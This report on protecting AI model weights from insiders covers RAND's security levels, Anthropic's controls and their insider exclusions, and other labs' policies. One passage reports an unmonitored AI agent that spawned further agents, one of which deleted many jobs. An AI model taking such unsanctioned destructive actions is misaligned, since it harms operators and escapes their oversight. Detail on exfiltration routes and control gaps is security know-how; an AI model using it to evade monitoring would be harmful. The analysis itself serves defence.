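An insider can take a very large amount of data from a secret network if nobody is monitoring it. The small size of hacking tools may explain how Williams took eight exploits, but the CIA estimated that Schulte took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Even the lowest figure is more than a hundred times the generous estimate for Ding's documents, and the highest is many times the size of a trillion-parameter model.

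Size may still have protected the CIA's best material. The agency kept the finished versions of its tools in a folder of several terabytes, and the task force judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have it, partly because so much data would have been "harder to export". The folder was also better protected than the rest, so size was not its only protection, and the task force was partly guessing from what WikiLeaks had chosen to publish. Still, the judgment is consistent with the argument for limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights.

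The CIA also left most of its secret hacking tools open to people who did not need them. An AI developer could restrict access more easily than the CIA could, because most of its staff can work with a model without access to the model file, whereas programmers have to read and change a hacking tool's code to improve it.

Model weights would also be harder than exploits for a thief to sell or make useful to the public. Operation Zero advertised its prices, which in September 2023 went up to $20 million for some phone exploits, so Williams knew where to go and roughly what to ask. Someone with a stolen model would probably have to find a buyer without an advertisement like that. The buyer would also need specialised hardware that a government could afford but most individuals could not, whereas an exploit needs very little computing power.

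After a successful theft, though, a model's owner would be in a much worse position than Trenchant. An exploit depends on a particular software flaw and may stop working once that flaw is fixed. Williams's contracts offered him extra payments for keeping his tools working after the sale, in one case $10,000 a month. A stolen model would not need such support, because its ability to write code or find flaws does not depend on any one mistake in someone else's software. No company can issue an update that removes that ability from a copy it doesn't control.

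The buyer of an exploit also has to use it sparingly, because each attack gives a defender another chance to notice the flaw and report it. A government might keep a stolen model to itself to preserve an advantage over its rivals, but the model would work just as well after heavy use or after others received copies. A private sale of weights could therefore become a public leak more easily than a private sale of exploits. Publishing a software flaw at least starts its repair, but publishing a model's weights would alert the developer to the theft without giving it anything to repair.

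The closest equivalent to a patch for a stolen model would be to fix the software it might attack. The CIA's task force criticised the cyber centre for building weapons without preparing for their exposure. An AI developer could avoid that mistake by using its own copy of a model to find flaws before anyone else does. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing already use its models this way. Fixing the flaws would reduce the harm from a leak even if nobody discovered the theft. But like Apple's updates, the fixes would protect only those who installed them, and they would not address uses of the model unrelated to hacking.

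## RAND's security levels for model weights

To guard its weights better than the CIA and Trenchant guarded their hacking tools, an AI company has to decide whom it wants to stop and what that would take. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five security levels for this, and later policies often use its terms. A company at SL1 can probably stop an amateur, and one at SL5 might stop the most capable states. Employees count among the attackers only from SL3 up.

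### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts: 14 from frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four who had previously worked at one, six from government, six from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats. With their help, RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation. It also compiled 38 kinds of attack in nine categories, including software flaws, stolen passwords, break-ins, compromised suppliers and the recruitment of staff. RAND then defined each security level as the protection a company needs against one class of attacker.

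The experts estimated how likely a single operation by each class was to succeed with each kind of attack. They used a five-point scale, on which 1 stands for a chance of up to 20 per cent and 5 for more than 80 per cent. The last column of this table counts the kinds of attack that scored 4 or 5:

| Attacker | Resources | Level that should stop it | Kinds of attack (of 38) with at least a 60 per cent chance |
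|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 | 0 |
| Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 | 2 |
| Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million (an insider has less money but more access) | SL3 | 13 |
| Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | SL4 | 18 |
| Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | SL5 | 29 |

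The experts estimated the chance that an attack would bring the attacker closer to the weights, not the chance that it would steal them, and they assumed a target with only SL1 protections. If a thief needed three such steps, each with an independent 60 per cent chance, all three would succeed about 22 per cent of the time (0.6³ ≈ 0.22). Better security would lower that figure, and repeated attempts would raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

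The scores are also less precise than they look. RAND collected initial estimates, showed the experts draft scores, and held workshops to debate them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND used what it calls a "center of mass" of opinion. The experts agreed more about weak attackers than about states.

Nobody can yet check the scores against a record of thefts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of model weights. RAND thinks the scores may be too low, since states keep their best methods secret and most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. That is plausible, though people who work in security may also tend to overestimate attackers. The scores are most useful for comparing one attacker with another.

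### What each level asks of insiders

At SL1 a company mostly trusts its staff. It limits access to the weights to groups that need it and logs who opens them. SL2 adds stronger protection against outsiders. The company keeps the weights encrypted on servers and off laptops, and anyone who works with them directly needs a physical security key. But the whole development team may still have access. RAND notes that SL2 does not cover insiders, although they are "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level".

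At SL3, most employees would use the weights only through a narrow interface, a program that passes a request to the model and returns the result without revealing the weights. Researchers who need more freedom could run their own code beside the weights, on a machine that strictly limits how much data can leave. RAND's example is a limit of one gigabyte a month, at which one researcher would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to remove a terabyte. RAND recommends a wide safety margin, since a compressed or partial copy might still be worth having. The most flexible work would happen in an isolated room, where engineers could handle the weights freely but could not connect to an outside network or bring storage devices in or out.

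RAND would also limit access at SL3 to at most 100 people who can run code under an output limit, 50 who can use the isolated room and 20 who can make copies of the weights. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each full copy, and at least two people would have to approve any change to sensitive code. This kind of rule, called two-party authorization, means a lone thief has to persuade or deceive a colleague. The rule fails if the colleague approves requests without reading them, or if the system has a way round the second approval.

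An SL3 company would check the background of every employee and rescreen those with access to the weights every six months. Repeated screening could reveal a change such as Linwei Ding's second job. RAND also wants staff to report worrying behaviour. It cites a US Department of Defense report which found that people had noticed such behaviour in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data.

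At SL4, RAND assumes that an attacker may have taken over several employees' computers or have an intelligence service's support. It therefore moves the most important limits from software into hardware, which is harder to alter remotely. Low-capacity cables would limit all data leaving the machines that hold the weights to, for example, 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. Changes to the code that controls access would wait at least 24 hours, so that several people could see and block them. The company would vet people with direct access about as strictly as the US Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people who work with nuclear weapons. It would also run monitoring systems that most employees could not see, which Trenchant could have used against Peter Williams.

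At SL5 the weights stay on a completely isolated network, or inside a special device that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output it. Everyone who enters has an escort, and several people review anything that leaves. RAND asks for eight independent layers of protection, each of which should hold even if all the others fail, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. RAND describes the lower levels as "likely" to stop the attackers they are designed for, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

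### Keeping weights encrypted in use

Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is on a disk or moving across a network. But a computer must decrypt the weights to run a model, and an administrator who controls the computer may then be able to read them. At SL4, RAND would prevent this with confidential computing. The processor sets aside a sealed area, creates the decryption key inside it, and never releases the key. Only code that the company has reviewed and digitally signed can run there, and it returns only the model's answers. An administrator who copied the file from the disk could not decrypt it.

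The experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step. In mid-2024, however, RAND considered the technology immature on GPUs, the chips that run large models, and noted that existing versions did not protect against someone with physical access to the hardware. Confidential computing also requires trusting the people who can sign code. If one person could approve any program for the sealed area, that person could still reach the weights, so the company would need two-party authorization for signing as well.

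### What security costs research

Much of this protection slows researchers down. Many of the tools they use to debug a model or study its internal workings need to read all of the weights. RAND acknowledges that these tools, in their current form, do not fit any of its SL3 arrangements. A company could rewrite them or move the work to an isolated room, but either would slow the work, including safety research that depends on examining a model's internals.

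SL4 and SL5 are much more burdensome than SL3. RAND expects that popular machine-learning software would fail an SL4 review because it relies on so much other code, so a company would have to secure it at great effort or build its own. RAND also doubts that a standard cloud service could meet SL4. At SL5, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. Monitoring methods that work in ordinary corporate networks may also be infeasible at the speed data moves through AI systems, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. A company that shuts machines down to contain a suspected intrusion also loses expensive computing time.

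RAND's experts disagreed about whether the added security justified such drawbacks. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some thought extremely useful and easy to live with, and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. RAND's answer to the dispute over access is the narrow interface, which suits staff who only put questions to a model or train it in standard ways. It is less useful for those who study the model's internals, for whom the dispute matters most.

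In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to cover research methods, after consulting 20 experts. They kept the five classes of attacker and added a parallel set of levels, with 44 kinds of attack. They expect employees to notice the constraints at level 3 and the company to operate differently at levels 4 and 5. At level 4, staff would report personal relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, and take compulsory holidays so that colleagues could spot anything odd while they were away. At level 5, the company would provide living quarters on site.

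These rules for methods are stricter than the ones for weights because an employee can leave with a method memorized. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely heavily on compartments, which keep any one person from learning all of a company's methods. Compartments protect a finished model less because a single file contains all of it. A company can also choose different levels for each, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

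In the 2026 study, the experts who wanted strong security and those who stressed its expense generally agreed that it was expensive and that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether protecting a particular secret was worth the disruption. A company will tend to choose less security than would be best for the public. As Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an AI company suffers only a fraction of the harm that a compromised model could do, and it falls behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they do not. Nevo led RAND's 2024 study and was arguing for a large government programme, but this part of his case doesn't depend on RAND's estimates.

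### How close SL5 is

In 2024 RAND wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Some of the necessary devices did not exist, and few companies know as much as a government about how foreign intelligence services operate. A year later, Nevo still thought the United States was years away from SL5. He proposed a national effort lasting two to three years, with small pilot sites followed by government-owned data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. According to the 2025 AI Frontiers commentary, SL5 is too expensive for any single company, and strict security could put off talented people used to Silicon Valley's open culture.

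RAND has since become more optimistic about securing facilities that run trained models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out an SL5 design for these facilities and concludes that companies or governments could build them today with proven technology. The design splits the system into separate parts connected by data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. The facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on who could enter. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but accepts that they would not suit most other uses.

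This is a substantial change from 2024, but it applies only to finished models. Before a model reached such a building, it would have spent months on the machines where employees trained and tested it. An insider would have more opportunity to leak it there than in a sealed facility with fixed software. RAND was also proposing that others begin detailed design and prototyping, so the facilities have not yet been built.

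Others are working on SL5 for AI companies more generally. In the May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described a task force of about 40 people that aimed to make SL5 an option for American laboratories within three years, or by about mid-2028. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it now has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers. The task force is preparing a technical plan and a standard.

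The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, has published an agenda for a July workshop that lists talks on a "RAND SL3 Standard", on SL5 requirements for data centres, and on a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2026). *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law-firm alert, reports that NIST has also released a first public draft on the security of AI data centres. The draft analyses threats and gaps and proposes basic measures. The work on SL3 may matter more for employee leaks than the work on SL5, because far more companies could adopt SL3 soon.

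### What developers say about their own level

AI Frontiers reported that in 2025 Google stated in its model card for Gemini 2.5, a document describing the model and its safeguards, that it had "been aligned with RAND SL2". SL2 does not cover insiders, so aligning with it gives no assurance of protection against Google's own staff. Google may well have had some such protection, since a company can adopt individual measures from a higher level.

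Nevo criticised Google DeepMind for planning to stop at SL2 even for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He also complained that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measure or benchmark for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both criticisms concern the companies' published plans as of 2025, which, like the Gemini 2.5 statement, are too old to show how either company protects its models in late 2026. Anthropic has published more about its individual controls.

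A company that names a security level is also assessing itself. "Aligned with" is a weaker claim than "meets", and RAND did not write its levels as a standard that an auditor could certify. In a separate study of how industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care enforce security rules, RAND identified four elements of a working system: capable leadership and institutions, clear requirements, verification, and enforcement. For model weights, the levels provide a rough version of the requirements. A public statement of SL2 is therefore useful mainly because somebody could later test it. One test that RAND recommends from SL3 upwards is to give outside specialists an employee's credentials and see how far they get.

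### Insiders on a scale built for outsiders

RAND ranks attackers mainly by money, staff and technical skill, a method that suits hackers better than employees. Joshua Schulte, for example, needed no budget to take the CIA's archives because his job had given him the knowledge and most of the access. RAND recognises this and places insiders at SL3 despite their small resources. It groups them with criminal gangs because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

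This grouping makes the estimates hard to apply to an employee. Each score describes the most capable attacker in its class, so the 13 promising kinds of attack in the third row of the table include some that a gang could carry out but a typical employee could not. For other attacks, the employee would be more dangerous than the gang. RAND gives no separate figure for an insider's chance of success, and only two of its 32 experts specialised in insider threats. But the experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

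The scale also treats employees and states as separate threats, though they may work together. The experts considered five ways of working through a company's people, and gave the most capable states more than an 80 per cent chance of making progress with each one at a lightly protected company. An SL3 company prepared for a disgruntled researcher might not withstand one backed by a foreign intelligence service. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that planted employees are still hard to detect and that even government security clearances are an imperfect defence.

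Narrow interfaces and limits on outgoing data are therefore more promising than vetting. Vetting requires a company to predict who will betray it, and Williams had passed that kind of test for much of his career. A limit on outgoing data applies equally to a loyal engineer, a thief and a spy using a stolen account. But a few people still have to set the limit, maintain the hardware and approve exceptions, and the company's security depends more on them as it restricts everyone else more tightly.

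## Anthropic's protections and the insiders they leave out

Anthropic's stated protections do not extend to guarding against the few employees who can access the model weights, the people it has to trust most. Anthropic admits this exclusion and has published more detail about its controls than its main rivals have. For a leak by a rogue employee, the exclusion matters more than most of the controls.

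### The controls of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. This level is part of Anthropic's own scale and is different from RAND's SL3. Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. The number alone is weak evidence of security because some controls matter much more than others, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main ones in some detail.

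The protection most relevant to an insider is two-party authorization. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic planned this rule in October 2024, along with research tools that work without direct access to the weights. Those tools are close to the narrow interface that RAND recommends.

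Anthropic lets staff computers run only software it has approved, which mainly protects honest employees from outsiders who trick them into opening a harmful program. It also requires extra reviews for some changes to the code that handles weights and security, and uses Claude to help with routine reviews. At the time, 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range its policy anticipated.

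Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten notable controls, some of which are described above. Anthropic also allows only approved company devices to log in to systems that contain weights, and it prevents anyone from saving weights to cloud storage outside the protected area. People with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.

### Why a slow exit helps the defender

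Egress bandwidth control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic described it as more experimental than its other controls, many of which follow established practices at other security-conscious organisations. In May 2025, Anthropic had only a preliminary version in place.

The control relies on a model being far larger than its answers. A 750-word answer takes up about 5 kilobytes, while a trillion-parameter model can take up a terabyte, 200 million times as much. A company can allow enough bandwidth for answers and still make transferring the model very slow.

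Slowing the transfer of a model gives security staff more chances to notice the unusual traffic, ask who is responsible and cut the connection before the copy is complete. A thief who could copy the model out in minutes might finish before anyone read the first alert. A limit on transfer speed could not have protected the documents Linwei Ding took from Google, because they were small enough to leave quickly under almost any limit that let people work.

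Anthropic expected eventually to set its limits on outgoing data so low that removing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for someone who had already broken into much of its network. In February 2026 it claimed only that the limits make such copying "more time-consuming and detectable". It has not published the limits. To restrict the flow of data, the company first had to find out what was leaving its systems and why, which also made unusual traffic easier to recognise.

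### Who counts as a sophisticated insider

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out when the company will strengthen its safeguards and whom they should stop. It divides insider risk into two kinds:

- Basic insider risk comes from people who have no access, permanent or temporary, to systems that process model weights.
- Sophisticated insider risk comes from people who have permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access.

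The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because the definition depends on permission, not skill. A newly hired engineer who is allowed to request an hour with the weights is a sophisticated insider, while an expert hacker in the finance department without that permission is a basic one.

Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop a hacker in finance, but left engineers and any employee working for a foreign state out of scope. The exclusion therefore covers the people who could complete the first step towards a leak by doing their jobs. Peter Williams, who could see everything on Trenchant's secure network, would have been in the excluded group.

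An engineer who is "out of scope" still needs a colleague's approval and still faces the limit on outgoing data, and Anthropic said that it would keep improving its defences against such people. But Anthropic does not claim that these measures would be enough, so nobody outside the company can cite ASL-3 as evidence that a determined employee with access to the weights would fail.

In a security drive in spring 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems. This makes theft harder because more people have to request access first. But under the definition, someone who loses standing access and can still request it remains a sophisticated insider, so the excluded group may be no smaller than before.

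### How Anthropic's reasons changed

Before version 2.2, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it put ASL-3 into effect. Making the standard easier to meet just before having to meet it looks bad, though the company explained its reasoning.

Anthropic's explanation was that the main danger behind ASL-3 was a model helping people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It thought that this would require many people to have a model without safeguards, and that they were more likely to get one by finding a general way past the hosted model's safeguards than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. ASL-3 also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, but there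 Anthropic mostly worried that a model would sabotage the company's work by itself, which does not require theft.

The argument about weapons holds if an employee keeps the file or sells it to one buyer, but not if the employee publishes it. LLaMA reached the public, probably through a single approved researcher, and everyone who downloaded it had an unguarded model. Having fewer potential thieves makes a leak less likely, but it doesn't limit how many people can use the model afterwards.

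The explanation also did not cover hacking, which later became Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos Preview. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations as something to keep investigating and set no threshold for them. As rud.is observes, hacking still had no chapter or formal rating of its own in the August 2026 risk report, although it influenced more of that report than any other subject. Anthropic therefore justified the exclusion by citing other dangers, but now relies on the same protections for a model it restricted because of hacking.

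In 2025 Anthropic had argued that it did not need protection against sophisticated insiders. Nine months later, in February 2026, it wrote that they remained out of scope because defending against them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". The later explanation is less comforting but more believable, since it agrees with RAND's view of how hard it is to stop insiders with direct access.

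According to rud.is, Anthropic kept the exclusion in August and added that no frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. It expected the problem to get worse because it was spreading its models across more data centres, whose operators vary in security, and because attackers were gaining from better AI faster than defenders. It was also making the legitimate service harder to misuse, through stricter customer checks and defences against distillation, which makes a stolen copy more attractive. Government restrictions have the same effect. The June order gave every foreign user of Mythos 5 a reason to want a copy that Anthropic could not switch off.

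### Commitments, goals and recommendations

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, the company separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It had concluded that a careful developer that stopped alone might simply leave the less careful ones in front. The change makes the policy more candid, but a reader now has to check how firmly Anthropic stands behind each statement about insiders:

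| Measure | Status in Anthropic's 2026 documents |
|---|---|
| Second person's approval for access to weights | In place |
| Limits on outgoing data | In place |
| AI review of records for worrying behaviour by insiders | Goal for 1 January 2027 |
| Most of a list of improvements across the company's security | Goal for 1 July 2027 |
| Restrictions on insiders up to the chief executive | Recommendation to the industry |
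| Assured protection against staff who can reach the weights | Out of scope |

The recommendation about chief executives comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The recommendation applies once AI can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large research teams. Anthropic thinks a developer should then be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not get much help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO".

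The wording mainly concerns people who misuse or alter a model inside the company, rather than people who leak it. The company's internal tools have fewer restrictions than the public service. A separate recommendation covers stolen weights and suggests security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. Anthropic promises to follow these recommendations only in certain situations, such as when it has a model this capable and is clearly ahead of every competitor.

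In November 2026, Anthropic wrote in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. By its own analysis, developers in its position should already be able to restrain a malicious chief executive, but its published documents do not show that Anthropic can.

Anthropic does plan closer monitoring. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on, Anthropic describes an "eyes on everything" state. It would keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage by employees or AI models.

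rud.is describes an incident from the August report that shows why the company wants this. An employee whose AI use was not being logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which also ran unmonitored, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic thinks this was a mistake but can't confirm it because it has no record of what happened. It found out only because the jobs were gone. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an unlogged theft might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have prevented the incident, but in August its monitoring still did not cover every employee.

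Anthropic has also become more doubtful about isolating the weights. In 2025 it thought it might eventually have to move them to networks with no outside connection, and it saw the limits on outgoing data as a step in that direction. By May 2026, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It also delayed the first phase of its long-range security research from May to the end of September so that the people involved could work on ordinary weaknesses first. Working on those first is probably right for stopping insiders, because a future design would not help with accounts that have too much access today.

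On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the release of its latest model by six weeks to develop new protections (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The delay makes customers wait longer for the model, but some employees already work with its weights.

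### What the public versions leave out

Anthropic removes some security details before publishing these documents. In the February report, it withheld a passage attached to the two-party rule and an entire appendix next to the one on weight security. According to rud.is, in August it again listed ten controls and attached caveats to six, but it blacked out the caveats and did not say which six controls they applied to.

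This is reasonable, since a list of exceptions would help a thief. A caveat may also be minor, such as an old system that the company has not yet converted. But an outsider can't tell a minor exception from a serious one, and the effectiveness of a control like two-party authorization depends on its exceptions. If a few administrators can open the weights without a second approval, the rule does not restrain the people it most needs to. Public information neither confirms nor rules out such an exception at Anthropic.

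Redaction also works better against outsiders than insiders. Anthropic gives the full version of its roadmap to all full-time employees. It used to promise the same for its risk reports, at least for staff with ordinary clearance, but since July it has promised the complete text only to a group of at least 200. It said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The change slightly reduces what a rogue employee could learn about the gaps, but it also leaves fewer colleagues who can object if the public version is misleading.

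*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the risk reports and the roadmap as gains in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Version 3.4 partly remedies this. When a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is heavily redacted, at least one outside reviewer must see each part almost in full and publish an assessment. Anthropic now says it has passed that threshold, so its next heavily redacted report should trigger the review. The reviewer would assess the company's reasoning, which is different from testing whether an employee could get the weights out.

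### Cloud providers and vendors

Anthropic serves its models partly through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so other companies' staff run some of the machines that process its weights. Google and Microsoft also develop their own AI models. A critic argued in an online discussion that the 2025 policy did not adequately cover cloud companies' staff. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage, but a cloud company's managers could direct staff who control the hardware.

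By the critic's account, Anthropic's side answered that the cloud companies' leaders have authorised access to the weights, because Anthropic cannot use their machines without granting it. They therefore count as sophisticated insiders, whom the policy excludes. The critic found this baffling. He argued that, by this reasoning, Anthropic apparently wouldn't treat it as a security incident if the head of a rival laboratory copied Claude's weights to a personal computer and studied the design.

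That last step goes too far, because a company can leave a kind of theft outside the scope of its standard without permitting it. A cloud provider that copied a customer's model would also face ruinous lawsuits and lose other customers. But the critic was right that the answer stretches the definition. The 2025 policy lists "internal employees" among the groups it covers, and few readers would count a competitor's executives as Anthropic's own staff. If those executives do count, the excluded group is also much larger than the group of Anthropic engineers who work with the weights.

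Anthropic's better defence is the requirement, already published in its ASL-3 report, that partners have security equivalent to its own, including protection against insider threats, approval before anyone gets access, and review of code by more than one person. On paper, this covers ordinary technicians in a partner's data centre, but how well it works depends on how closely Anthropic can inspect the partner's buildings and staff.

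The vendors that supply human feedback were a weaker point. Anthropic admitted in August that before April 2026 a hostile group could probably have got someone hired at one of them, for example to test the models by trying to misuse them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic later had a model search the vendors' past conversations for dangerous biology. The model flagged 1,197, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate testing exercises. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The vendors' workers had hosted access and could not have taken the weights, but the admission shows that Anthropic knew little about some of the people using its models.

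### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had taken under 12 hours to enter Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. They reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards for security research.

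The result is consistent with what Anthropic says about separating its most sensitive systems from the rest. It is weak evidence that the separation would hold, because the intruder may not have tried to reach the weights. Cathedral was also an outsider, so the incident did not test the two-party rule or any other control on employees with access. The incident is relevant to insider risk mainly because salary records and private messages could help a foreign intelligence service work out which employees have money troubles or a grievance.

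### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's main public policy on severe risks is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version calls for strong security once a model reaches "High" capability, including limiting each person's access to what their work requires. It describes these controls in general terms and does not define which insiders they should be able to stop. OpenAI's position is harder to criticise than Anthropic's only because it is less specific. The company's handling of the recorder in its conference room shows that it investigates its own staff, but reveals little about how it protects weights.

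Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its security recommendations on RAND's levels. The September 2025 version recommends SL2 for models that could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. RAND's levels address insiders only from SL3 up, so Google's recommendations cover them only for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research.

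Anthropic likewise makes its strongest statements about insiders when discussing automated research. A model restricted because of its hacking abilities, as Mythos Preview was, would not by itself trigger the insider protections either company describes.

### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. But the law does not set a minimum level of security, so a developer with weak protections can comply by describing them accurately and keeping to them. Anthropic addresses the law in a compliance document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

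SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which include theft of weights if it results in death or injury. If an employee copied a model and nobody had yet been harmed, that provision would not require the company to tell the state, even though a warning would be most useful then.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is stricter on both points. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Signatories with the most capable models must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and must include insiders. They must also check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could gain access to unreleased weights, and report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

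The code does not distinguish basic insiders from sophisticated ones. Anthropic could argue that it meets the requirement by defending against most of its staff and placing some controls on the rest. A regulator could reasonably reply that background checks on people with access to the weights make little sense unless companies are supposed to guard against those people.

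## Kimi K3 and the hardware needed to run a large model

If an employee published the weights of a model like Mythos 5, almost nobody who downloaded them could run the model at home. The best evidence for this is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, introduced on 16 July 2026. Moonshot AI put the weights on Hugging Face on 27 July. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat the other models the company had tested. K3 gives a rough idea of who could use a near-frontier model once its weights were public.

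### The hardware K3 needs

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, forty times as many as Miqu. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the official description of the model, calls it a "mixture of experts". Most of the network consists of 896 smaller networks, called experts, and the model uses 16 of them for each token. Processing a token therefore involves only 104 billion parameters and takes much less computation, but all the experts must stay in memory because the next token may require different ones.

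Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download. ifanr's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026) calculates that 25 Mac minis with 64 GB of memory each could just about hold it, but they would probably be too slow to use because home computers lack the fast links that connect processors in a data centre. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of a widely used program for running models, recommends a server with eight NVIDIA B300 or eight AMD MI355X processors, though K3 "can barely fit" on the NVIDIA server. The server also needs free memory for the conversation. The website of SGLang, a rival program, gives a figure of about 27 kilobytes per token on each processor, so a conversation of a million tokens, the longest K3 allows, would take up about 27 GB on each.

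Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for efficiency, but the model can run on fewer. Hyperstack, a cloud company, explains that the model runs more efficiently when many processors share fast connections. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026) puts the cost of 64 processors at more than 17 million yuan (about $2.4 million) and their power use at nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary home can supply. At the same price per processor, eight would cost about $300,000.

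But a user can also rent the hardware. The day after Moonshot published the weights, Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 of NVIDIA's older H100 processors, at $64 an hour. The model was ready to answer eleven minutes after the software started. Many individuals could afford to rent these processors for an evening, so using such a model briefly is easier than one would expect from the purchase price. The renter still needs to know how to set up the model and to find a cloud company willing to provide the machines.

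### A trillion parameters in memory

Closed developers rarely publish the size of their models, so a leaked one could be larger or smaller than K3. A trillion parameters is a convenient example, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* describes a real model of that size. The table compares a model that large with home computers and with a server containing eight B300s, which has a little over two terabytes of memory on its processors.

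| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | Share of an eight-B300 server | Home computers with 64 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | About nine-tenths | 32 |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | About half | 16 |
| 4 | 500 GB | About a quarter | 8 |

The 16-bit version would leave the server little memory for conversations, but the 4-bit version would fit easily. Neither would fit on one home computer, and storing each weight in fewer bits can't solve this. A computer with 64 GB of memory would have about half a bit for each of a trillion weights, too little to record even whether each one is positive or negative. The user would have to remove part of the model.

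Some of the rounding errors from quantisation cancel out, but others carry through the layers and change the answer. Developers can reduce this effect by compressing the sensitive parts of a model less. SGLang reports that K3 uses four bits for most of its experts' weights but more for parts such as the router, which chooses the experts. This is one reason the file is 1.56 terabytes rather than the 1.4 terabytes that four bits per parameter would give.

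Moonshot AI trained K3 with the rounding already applied, starting from the stage at which the model learned from example answers, so that the rest of the training could compensate for it. Someone who compressed a stolen 16-bit file would have skipped this step and would probably lose more quality. It is unclear how much quality K3 itself lost, since Moonshot gives no scores for a version without rounding.

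### Why most people would use a host

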